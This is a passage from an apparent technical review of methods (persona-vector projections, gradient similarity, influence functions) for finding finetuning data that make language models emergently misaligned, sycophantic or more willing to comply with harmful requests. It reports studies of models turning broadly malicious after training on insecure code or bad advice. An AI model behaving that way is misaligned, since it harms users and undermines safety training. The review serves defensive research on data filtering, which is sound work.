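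### From the gradient to the projection difference

Kowal and colleagues justify the projection difference by saying that a large loss gradient corresponds to a large gap between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response. They then write the two as proportional. With the sign restored, the claim is

−v·g ∝ v·(h̄(y) − h̄(y′))

There is something to this, as the last layer shows. If one ignores the final normalisation, the model scores each possible next token k by the dot product of the activation with a fixed output vector uₖ, and turns the scores into probabilities pₖ. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss for the actual next token y then gives

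−g = u_y − Σₖ pₖuₖ

The negative activation gradient is thus the output vector of the token in the data, minus the average output vector under the model's predicted token probabilities. Like the projection difference, it compares the data with what the model would have produced.

But the gradient depends on how well the model predicts each next token from the training text before it, whereas the projection difference compares the model's activations over two complete responses. In a long malicious answer, the model may assign very low probability to the first few words. Given those words, it predicts more malicious text, so the later tokens have low loss and small gradients. The activations can still stay high along v to the last token, because the text remains malicious. The projection difference weights all these tokens equally, while most of the gradient comes from the opening.

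Persona vectors also come from middle layers, where the formula for −g above doesn't hold. The gradient there depends on how all the later layers respond to a small change in the activations, and the projection difference doesn't involve those layers.

The two scores agree in one important case, when the training response is a random sample from the model itself. A small change to an activation that makes some continuations more likely must make others less likely, since probabilities add up to one, and these effects cancel exactly when averaged over the model's own samples. The expected gradient component is therefore zero. The expected projection difference is also zero, because y and y′ come from the same distribution. The plain projection may still be large.

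Suppose a user asks for a villain's speech in a play. The training response is menacing and has a projection of 12 on the "evil" vector, but the model's own response would have 11.5. Another user asks for a cake recipe, and the training response includes a few contemptuous remarks. Its projection is −15, while the model's own response would have −22. Plain projection ranks the speech far above the recipe, but the projection difference is 0.5 for the speech and 7 for the recipe, so the model has more to learn from the recipe.

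Agreement at zero doesn't make the scores proportional elsewhere. Correlating them on the same dataset would be easy, but Kowal and colleagues compared only the influence function, Concept Influence, the projection difference and the plain projection, which they call Vector Filter. They therefore have no filtering result for the bare gradient component, the score that connects the two halves of their chain.

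Among the four scores, those that use the persona vector tended to agree with one another, whether or not they involved gradients. The influence function and Concept Influence, which share the Hessian and the training gradients and differ only in φ, correlated at just 0.37 to 0.45 outside the medical data. What one measures influence on seems to matter at least as much as how exactly one computes it.

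### Projections as forecasts for a whole dataset

The projection difference comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who used it to identify finetuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that their work found strong correlations between projections of training data onto persona vectors and behavioural changes after training.

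A correlation across datasets is a good basis for deciding whether to train on a dataset, but a weaker one for deciding which examples to delete. Averaging over thousands of examples removes noise that would dominate a single example's score, so a score can rank datasets correctly while ranking the examples within each one badly.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, applied the "evil" vector to a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and two sets of health advice. GPT-5 wrote one set after being told to be malicious, and the other contained advice that was merely wrong. The malicious set moved the model further along the vector and produced stronger "evil" behaviour. But two datasets can't establish a correlation, and a person skimming these two would also predict that the malicious set would have the stronger effect. Su and colleagues acknowledge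 that their evidence from persona vectors is correlational.

They call their measurement a projection difference, which compares two texts, but their description fits a finetuning shift, which compares two models. A finetuning shift can be measured only once training has begun, so their measurement may not have been a forecast.

Once a run is under way, a developer can track the shift directly. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), the researchers run the model on 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint, average its last-token activations across the prompts, and project the average onto a set of trait directions from the original model. This avoids having to predict how the data will change the weights, but it requires starting the run.

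### Removing the most influential examples

Kowal and colleagues tested their four scores by retraining. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained:

- extreme opinions with made-up statistics, in answer to survey questions;
- dangerous medical advice, such as skipping insulin doses;
- code with security flaws;
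- wrong solutions to primary-school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard collection.

Each finetuning run was a single pass over the data with LoRA. The researchers scored every example, removed either the most or the least influential ones, and finetuned the original model again on the rest. A language model then rated the result from 0 to 100 for "evil" or sycophancy. If a score works, removing the highest-ranked examples should lower the trait, and removing the lowest-ranked should raise it.

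All four scores passed this test in most settings, but their order depended on the model and the trait:

| Model and trait | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The two projection scores beat the influence function on opinions and medical advice, and did worse on the maths data. |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | The projection difference and Concept Influence both beat the influence function on all four datasets. The projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
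| Llama-3.1-8B, both traits | The influence function did worse than the scores based on the vector. Plain projection did well, above all for sycophancy on opinions and medical advice. |

The maths data are the hardest case and the most relevant to emergent misalignment. Plain projection sometimes failed entirely on them, probably because a wrong calculation doesn't seem malicious, so its activations along the "evil" vector barely differ from those of a correct one. If training on wrong calculations still makes a model malicious, the connection must depend on the weights, which projection doesn't take into account.

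Concept Influence's advantage on such data could come from its use of gradients or from its access to the finetuned model and that model's most malicious replies. The projection scores used only the original model. Kowal and colleagues call for a more systematic comparison of the original and the finetuned model across all the methods.

The sycophancy results fit the example of the villain's speech. The unmodified Qwen model already scored about 5 for sycophancy, and Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped pick out the examples that would make it more sycophantic. The subtraction should matter less for a trait the model never shows.

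Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples often made the model considerably more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the full mixture gave a score near 1, and a subset chosen by influence gave one about ten times higher. A model can therefore have a low trait score after a full run even when part of the data would do much more damage on its own.

The half-and-half mixture makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Filtering with a fairly crude score can remove mostly bad examples when half the data is bad. If only one example in a hundred is bad, the same filter may discard many good examples for each bad one it removes.

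The timings differ widely. For 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset, the four scores took:

- plain projection: 57 seconds;
- projection difference: 142 seconds;
- influence function: 1,161 seconds;
- Concept Influence: 1,170 seconds.

The figures for the two influence methods leave out the time spent estimating and inverting the Hessian, so the real gap is larger. The projection difference takes longer mostly because it requires generating the model's own responses. At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with plain projection and more than 13 days with Concept Influence.

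### Ordinary instruction data

Plain projection, the score that takes the least compute, also did best on data not designed to be harmful. Kowal and colleagues finetuned the base version of Qwen2-7B, which had no instruction training, on the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, a human-written collection that is about 2 to 3% toxic. Training on all the English data raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to about 2.3. Training on only the 5% scored safest by plain projection produced the same conversation score of 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

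Toxic messages written by people are usually toxic on the surface, which a plain projection picks up, so this is nearly the opposite of the maths case. The improvement is also only 1.5 points out of 100. Some of it may come from training on a twentieth of the data, since the "evil" score rose with the amount of training.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why finetuning on innocuous instruction data often makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. They found that finetuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts internally, but had moved along a compliance direction. This direction is the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on refusals. They therefore scored each training example by its projection difference along it.

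Instead of generating the model's own response, Zhang and colleagues use the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any output. This takes about as much compute as plain projection and still corrects for the prompt. A gap between prompt and response activations affects the ranking only if it varies from prompt to prompt. To check the shortcut, they correlated the average score of several datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the responses in them were. The correlation was strong, which supports using the score to describe the data, but the check didn't test whether the score predicts behaviour after training.

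Retraining is a better test. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, removed the highest-scoring 20% and finetuned on the rest. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark that each model answered harmfully. GradSafe and Bi-Anchoring are filters that compare an example's weight gradient with the gradients of known safe or harmful examples.

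| Model | Before finetuning | No filter | GradSafe | Bi-Anchoring | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.75 | 23.75 | 17.75 | 17.75 | 14.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.00 | 61.75 | 58.25 | 52.00 | 32.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.50 | 61.75 | 59.75 | 60.25 | 26.75 |

DataShield did best on all three models, but on two of them the finetuned model was still about three times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer. Removing the worst fifth of the data isn't enough, which suggests that the push toward compliance is spread across much of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues report similar experiments on Dolly, another instruction dataset, but those results need checking because GradSafe's scores for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are identical to two decimals on all three benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

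Both high and low scores helped predict the effect of training. Llama-3-8B answered 63.75% of the harmful requests after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 36.75% after training on 1,000 random ones, and 1.5% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The 1.5% is well below the model's rate before this training. However, a model that refuses more requests of every kind would also do well on this benchmark, so that figure alone doesn't show that low-scoring data are good for a model.

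It is less clear what the score detects in data like these. Nearly every request in Alpaca is harmless, and the original model would have complied too. By the reasoning above, the difference in compliance between the training response and the model's own should be close to zero for most examples. Zhang and colleagues observe that open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to degrade safety. The compliance direction may therefore also encode an answer's style or length, which could explain some of the filter's success.

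### Pairs of preferred and rejected responses

In preference training, the point of comparison comes from the dataset instead of the model's own response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri represent each pair by the average activation on the accepted response minus the average on the rejected one, and score it by the cosine between this difference and a behaviour vector. The analogy with gradients is closer here than in ordinary finetuning, because the DPO loss also contrasts the two responses.

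They applied the method to OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose 378,341 preference pairs are public. Before DPO, the model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused the bare requests, but it complied about 7.6% of the time when a user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused.

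Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the whole DPO run. They compared their vector with LESS, a method that ranks training examples by the similarity of their gradients to those of test examples, and with a language model that rated the toxicity of both responses. The percentages are harmful response rates after retraining. The rate was 7.63% when nothing was removed.

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
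|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | – |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | $320 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | $500 |
| Behaviour vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | $30 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the vector gave the lowest rate overall. When only 3,000 were removed, both gradients and the judge did clearly better than the vector, so the vector seems worse at finding the few most harmful pairs but better at finding the many moderately harmful ones. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for examples less like the test cases.

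Differences of half a point in this table probably mean little. The published error bars cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs, and the three random removals differ by up to 1.5 points. The rise for gradient similarity from 3.10 to 5.78 is larger, but it also comes from comparing two retrained models.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried swapping the labels of the top-ranked pairs, so that the refusal became the accepted response. Swapping 30,000 pairs ranked by the vector cut the harmful rate to 1.66%, but also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 72.5% to about 68%. With 12,000 swaps, the harmful rate was 6.33% using the vector, which was worse than random swaps (5.16%) and gradient similarity (2.57%). A ranking that works well for deleting data may therefore work poorly for relabelling it.

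The vector's compute advantage also applies only to the ranking. To build the vector, the researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the formatting instruction, from the models before and after DPO. A language model then rated all of these responses, about 3.2 million, for toxicity, and only 150 of the prompts showed the behaviour clearly enough to use. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the judge needed none of them. This work is unnecessary for a known trait with a ready-made persona vector, but someone must first find a behaviour that appears only after training.

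## Comparing the gradients of training examples with one another

Scores based on a feature direction require someone to choose a behaviour in advance and find its direction. Without such a direction, researchers can still compare each training example's weight gradient with the gradient of an unwanted answer, the gradients of other examples, or a set of directions learned from the whole dataset. These comparisons can reveal connections that nobody thought to look for. However, a similarity score may reflect the format of two texts more than the behaviour in them.

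### What gradient similarity measures

TracIn's dot product of weight gradients estimates how much training on one example lowers the loss on another. Many studies use the cosine instead, which ignores the lengths of the gradients. An example that the model already predicts well can have a high cosine even though training on it would change the model very little.

For a single weight matrix, each gradient is a sum of terms gₛxₛᵀ over the tokens. The dot product of two such gradients G and G′ is

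⟨G, G′⟩ = Σₛ Σₜ (gₛ·g′ₜ)(xₛ·x′ₜ)

where s runs over the tokens of one example and t over those of the other. A pair of tokens contributes much only if both the gradients at the matrix's output and the inputs to the matrix are similar. The gradient component along a feature leaves out the inputs, so the comparison of weight gradients keeps information about the shared weights that the component discards.

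Keeping the inputs also makes the comparison sensitive to wording. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, and tokens from two Python functions typically have a cosine of 0.7 for both the inputs and the gradients. Each pair of tokens contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the cosines between a Python function and a piece of malicious advice are 0.1, each pair contributes only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Differences of this size could easily hide a real connection between insecure code and malice.

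### Compressing gradients

The gradient of a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so storing the gradients of a million examples would take 64 petabytes. Researchers therefore compute only part of the gradient, compress it, or both. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* uses a single matrix in the last layer, and even that gives 26 million numbers per example.

The usual way to compress gradients is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. With suitable scaling, the dot product of two short lists equals the dot product of the original gradients on average, and the error shrinks as the lists get longer. When gradients are compressed to 256 numbers, two unrelated ones typically have a cosine of around 0.06 or −0.06 instead of 0.

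The random matrix can itself become too large. Compressing the gradient of a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix to 1,024 numbers would take a random matrix with 16 billion entries. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, avoid this by building on two earlier methods, LoGRA and LoRIF:

1. For each token, they multiply the weight matrix's input by one small random matrix and the gradient at its output by another. This gives two lists of 32 numbers.
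2. They multiply every number in one list by every number in the other and add up the results over all tokens. The resulting 32 by 32 matrix is a compressed version of the full gradient.
3. They replace this matrix with the closest one of the form uvᵀ, which takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024.
4. To compare two examples, they compute (u·u′)(v·v′) for each weight matrix and add up the results.

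They also backpropagate through only the last four layers, which they report as a 92% speedup. With these changes, they process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

The number of layers was chosen using a maths task. The task tested how well the compressed gradients predicted which test questions a model would newly answer correctly after training, based on each question's similarity to the training data. The AUC, the probability that a newly solved question scores higher than one that isn't, was 0.684. Chance would give 0.5, so the compressed gradients carry some information about what a model learns, but not much. The last four layers also come after the middle layers, where persona vectors tend to have the most effect on behaviour.

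### From choosing useful data to finding harmful data

Researchers first used gradient matching on language models mainly to find useful training data. One well-known method is *LESS* (2024), by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, which Xiao and Aranguri later compared with their behaviour vector. A developer supplies a few examples of a target task. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains, LESS then computes the cosine similarity between the gradient of each target example and the update that Adam would make on each training example, averaged over several checkpoints. LESS uses LoRA gradients and a random projection to save space.

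Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but choosing the data afterwards took less than a minute. *LESS* concludes that the selected data match the reasoning skills the target task requires.

Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson turned the method around in 2024 to find benign data that make a model unsafe. They scored each training example z by

g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

where g_harm comes from harmful requests paired with answers, and g_safe from the same requests paired with refusals. They used only the first ten tokens of each response. Reddy and colleagues recount that finetuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised the rate of successful attacks on the model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. This score is also the Bi-Anchoring filter that DataShield outperformed in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

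None of the selected examples was harmful, but unusually many were lists, bullet points and maths questions. Harmful instructions are often lists too, so the method may have matched the format of the harmful answers. Training on the selected examples still damaged the model, perhaps because training on lists teaches a model to start listing steps whatever the request.

### Shared behaviour or shared form

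*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether gradients reflect the task or the format by varying the two independently. Gradients from pairs of benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark in two different formats had a similarity of about 0. The pattern held across model families and sizes, and from the earliest checkpoints of pretraining onward. The data that LESS selected for each of various targets also contained too many examples in the target's own format, which casts doubt on the claim that LESS matches reasoning skills.

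Less systematic evidence supports the same conclusion. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared retrieved training examples side by side and found, in at least one case, no obvious difference between those chosen by gradients and those chosen by keyword overlap.

Gradients reflect more than the number of words that examples share. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) compared the gradients of word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words at its input. The gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 when two sentences both used it as a negation, but −0.05 when the second sentence used it in "not only … but", where it doesn't negate anything.

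Several controls can help tell shared behaviour from shared form:

- Write the same harmful content in several formats, and harmless content in the same formats. Similarity that reflects behaviour should survive a change of format.
- Subtract the gradient of a harmless answer to the same question, as He and colleagues did with refusals. This removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their subject and language.
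- Rank the data by length, loss and keyword overlap as well. Gradients are worth their cost only if they do better.
- Retrain without the highest-ranked examples, and compare the result with removing random ones. This shows whether the examples matter, but not why.

### The same code with two different prompts

To control for the form of the response, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* compares the gradients of 400 insecure-code examples with those of 400 examples from the educational control, which has the same code but a different stated purpose. It computes the gradients on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before any finetuning on either dataset. Gradients within a dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often orthogonal or had negative cosine similarity. The paper concludes that the two datasets may push the model in opposing directions.

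The negative cosines are weak evidence for this, because the paper centres the data first. Centring two groups of equal size places their averages on opposite sides of zero, however similar they were before. For example, gradients of (10, 1) from one dataset and (10, −1) from the other have a cosine of 0.98, so they push the model in almost the same direction. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The analysis does show that the two groups of gradients differ, but one would need the uncentred cosines to tell whether they oppose each other.

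It is also unclear whether the user's intent explains the difference. The educational prompts contain stock sentences, including a note that the code is vulnerable on purpose, and the insecure-code prompts have no equivalent. This repetition could make the educational gradients resemble one another regardless of what the sentences say. The paper notes that structural differences between the datasets could be responsible. A third set of prompts, with an equally repetitive note about something irrelevant such as the operating system, would help separate the two explanations. Taking a training step on each dataset would show more directly whether the datasets move the model in different directions.

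### Insecure code and the harmful answers that follow

Reddy and colleagues asked whether the gradients of insecure code resemble those of the malicious answers that a model gives after training on it. They used the finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model that Betley's team had released and a version of Mistral-Small-24B that another researcher had finetuned in the same way. They collected each model's answers to questions unrelated to code and had Claude pick out the clearly misaligned answers. Then they scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar each example's gradient was, on average, to the gradients of these answers.

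The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Both sets consist of similar code, so a difference in format between code and conversation can't explain a high AUC.

| Model that computes the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before finetuning | AUC after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
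| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The finetuned Mistral model shows a strong connection, but the original models show almost none. Reddy and colleagues infer that the connection appears only once a model has become misaligned. If so, developers can't use this measurement as a warning before training. In unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. With 12,000 examples, these differences from 0.5 are probably not sampling noise, but they are too small to sort individual examples well.

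The AUC of 0.247 is the most puzzling because it means the secure code scored higher about three times out of four. If Qwen's gradients captured nothing about Mistral's answers, the AUC would be near 0.5. The model and the code were the same as in the row above, and both sets of answers were clearly misaligned, so the score must depend heavily on something in the answers other than their harmfulness. Scoring the same code against harmless answers from each model would help identify it.

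Finetuning also changes the gradients on the two kinds of code for a simpler reason, which is that the model gets better at predicting insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* found that the same Qwen model's average loss per response on insecure code fell from 105 before finetuning to 18 afterwards. The finetuned model's gradients on insecure code therefore reflect what it hasn't yet learned, which may differ from what originally made it misaligned.

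### Filtering a large instruction dataset

Reddy and colleagues then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 finetuning examples. They computed gradients with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and compared them with those of 43,469 unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses and trained four models on the rest. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded afterwards with GCG, a standard method that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

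| Model | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' score | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

Gradient similarity gave the lowest rate for every model, with each figure averaged over three training runs. It also did best against an attack spread over several conversation turns, though by smaller margins. Performance on other tasks stayed about the same. The scores came from a model smaller than any of the four and from a different family than three of them, so gradients from one model can be useful for another.

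The comparison with the judge is less informative than it looks. The judge rated each example from 0 to 5 for safety, and random draws broke ties at the cutoff. This method removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven very different subsets, including maths, code and science. Nearly all of these examples probably scored 0, so the ones removed were mostly picked at random. If so, only about 5% of the whole dataset scored above 0, and roughly three quarters of all the examples removed were picked at random.

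The removed data suggest that gradient similarity partly reflects subject and form. The filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets about harmful requests. Some of the removed examples were refusals, which share their subject with the unsafe responses but should make a model safer. In WildChat, a set of real conversations, the filter was also more likely to remove English examples than those in other major languages, and the unsafe responses are in English. If the filter discards protective examples along with damaging ones, that might explain why removing 40% of the data was worse than removing 20%. For Llama-3.2-1B, removing 40% brought the attack rate back up to 39%.

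Reddy and colleagues also noticed less obvious patterns. Maths solutions containing error messages from failed code were 1.71 times as likely to be removed as other examples in the same subset, and requests to "write a Python function" were 1.74 times as likely. They suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but stress that they haven't shown these features to be harmful. One could test this for error messages by removing only the examples that contain them and retraining.

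### Which bad advice does the most damage

A harmfulness filter does little to distinguish between examples when every example in a dataset is bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether some bad examples contribute more to emergent misalignment than others. They finetuned OLMo-3-7B on about 5,900 pieces of wrong advice from one of three fields (cars, careers or education), using data from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. The finetuned model answered each of 44 test questions ten times, and a judge rated the answers.

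They combined the gradients of these answers, giving one sign to answers that were worse than the model's average for each question and the opposite sign to those that were better. This largely cancels features that all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice. They then ranked the training examples by similarity to the combined gradient and retrained the model twelve times for each selection to average out chance.

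A model trained on the full career advice dataset gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference, but removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. Training on only the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on only the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rates for the tenths in between roughly followed the order of influence, so the scores were informative across the whole dataset.

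Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well as an influence function that approximates the Hessian with EK-FAC. An example's length and loss predicted little or nothing. These controls and the retraining make this the strongest evidence here that gradient similarity reflects more than surface form. However, the scores, like those from Concept Influence, require a model that has already been through the finetuning.

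WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text, separated examples less well when all the advice was bad. In a mixture of good and bad advice, it identified the bad examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for the influence function. Yet removing the examples the influence function ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing those WildGuard ranked highest, even though fewer of them were bad, so how bad an example looks is evidently different from how much it misaligns a model.

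The rankings also differ between models. When Paulo and colleagues ranked the same data with other models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for careers and education. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. Retraining confirmed that scores from another model usually work, but less well than a model's own. There was no clear pattern among models of the same family. A developer therefore can't assume that the worst examples for one model are also the worst for another.

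The examples ranked highest and lowest by influence look different to a reader. In one of the top ten, the assistant tells someone returning to work to claim that they had been undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the bottom ten, it recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for properties such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential harm. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did. They report finding no convincing explanation for why some examples are more influential.

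Influential examples may have their effect partly because they teach the narrow task better. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the dataset gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for one trained on the full dataset.

### Directions shared by many examples

The studies so far all compare the data with something already known to be bad. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) instead looks for structure in the training gradients alone. Its method resembles a sparse autoencoder but splits up gradients rather than activations. It approximates each example's gradient as a combination of a few directions, or atoms, from a dictionary of 500. Because the atoms are directions in weight space, adding a multiple of one to the weights should strengthen or weaken whatever it represents.

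Rosser computed gradients for 5,000 general instruction examples on Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, using LoRA on some of its attention matrices, which gave 2.2 million numbers per example. Before building the dictionary, Rosser reduced these to 6,800 and rescaled them by the EK-FAC estimate of curvature to keep a few very high-curvature directions from dominating. An atom's coherence is the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most.

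Only five atoms had a coherence above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Another 38 were above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures. The atoms reflected the kind of task more than the topic, which fits what Kim and colleagues found about answer formats. Bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms.

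Rosser then changed the weights along five of the atoms and counted how often the corresponding behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions:

| Atom | Coherence | Unmodified | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

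The rise in bulleted lists is hard to explain as random damage to the model. The drops to zero are less convincing, because a model can stop producing a format by becoming less coherent, and the yes/no atom did make the model less coherent at high strengths. Applying random changes of the same size to the model would show how much of each drop has nothing to do with the atom. All five tests measure surface patterns such as bullet characters, so they don't show that an atom can capture a trait like malice.

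Finding an atom, unlike building a persona vector, doesn't require anyone to suspect the behaviour beforehand. A vector for "evil" wouldn't have revealed that a dataset teaches the model to ask for missing input. But a persona vector's label comes from how researchers built it, whereas Rosser had to label each atom by reading its top 20 examples and guessing what they shared. Similarity with a harmful answer also needs interpretation, because it doesn't identify which aspect of the answer an example matches.

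### Learning a feature from pairs of gradients

*GRADIEND* (2025) introduced a method that makes gradients easier to interpret by starting from a known contrast. It compares the gradients for two possible words in the same place. Suppose the missing word in a German sentence is "der". The factual gradient comes from the loss on "der", and the counterfactual gradient comes from the loss on an alternative such as "die". Subtracting the counterfactual gradient from the factual one and adding the result to the weights makes "der" less likely and "die" more likely.

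A small network then learns what many such pairs have in common. In the version that Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) use in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, an encoder compresses the counterfactual gradient into a single number h between −1 and 1:

h = tanh(wₑ·∇ + bₑ)

A decoder turns this number back into a full-sized vector, h·w_d + b_d, and is trained to make that vector as close as possible to the difference between the two gradients. Replacing "der" with "die" should give a value of h near one end of the scale, and replacing "die" with "der" should give a value near the other end. Pairs in which both words are the same should give a value near zero and no update. After training, researchers can choose a value of h, decode it, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's weights. Unlike steering, this changes the model permanently and requires no intervention at run time.

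German articles are a good test of whether a model tracks a word's form or its grammatical role, because "der" marks both the masculine nominative and the feminine dative. Drechsel and colleagues trained the network on one change of gender or case at a time. The resulting weight updates often affected articles in other grammatical settings, and in several models the encoder gave the same sign to any swap of the same two words, whatever the grammatical reason. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations rather than abstract rules. A direction that a gradient method learns for a grammatical category can therefore mostly reflect a particular pair of words.

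In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) address this problem for sentiment by testing the network on words it hasn't seen. They trained it on positive words such as "great" and negative ones such as "bad" in BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The encoder separated the training words clearly and the new words less well, so it had learned something about sentiment beyond the individual words. They also used the method to compare features, and found that "Muslim" was associated with negative sentiment. They treat such associations as hypotheses because they had no null controls. One such control would be to train the network on two arbitrary groups of neutral words and measure how strong an association appears by chance.

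## Why narrow training data push on a broad feature

Gradients can connect insecure code or bad career advice to much broader misbehaviour, but they don't explain why the connection exists. A model finetuned on bad medical advice also moves along a direction that affects its answers on other topics, even though it could fit its training data by changing only its medical advice. Researchers have tried to explain this by the size of the weight change that the narrow and broad solutions each need, by the way a model stores its features, and by what the training data imply about their author.

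### Narrow data don't rule out a broad change

Even a linear model with two weights can learn something broader than its training topic. Let the badness of an answer be

b = w₁s + w₂m

where the input s is 1 on every prompt, and m is 1 on medical prompts and 0 on all others. Both weights start at zero, and every training example is a medical prompt with a target of b = 1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so both weights rise at the same rate until each is 0.5. Medical answers then have a badness of 1, and answers on every other topic have 0.5.

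The narrow solution, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, fits the data equally well. Gradient descent doesn't reach it because no training example shows what should happen outside medicine. A stronger shared input makes the spread worse, and with s = 3, badness on other topics reaches 0.9.

In this model, adding good answers on other topics reduces the badness on the remaining topics only gradually. If each topic has its own input, good answers on one other topic reduce it from 1/2 to 1/3, and good answers on eight reduce it to 1/10.

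### Training a narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tried this on real models. They mixed bad medical advice with good advice from a range of other fields, and it didn't give them a narrowly misaligned model. They then penalised the broad change directly, with a loss of the form

L = L_medical + λ · KL

The KL divergence here measures how far the finetuned model's token probabilities in other domains have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This worked, so a narrow solution is within the model's reach. They compared it with the general solution and found three advantages for the general one:

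- **Efficiency.** It reduces the training loss more for a weight change of the same size.
- **Stability.** Small perturbations to it raise the training loss less.
- **Significance.** For a weight change of the same size, it alters the model's predictions on pretraining text more.

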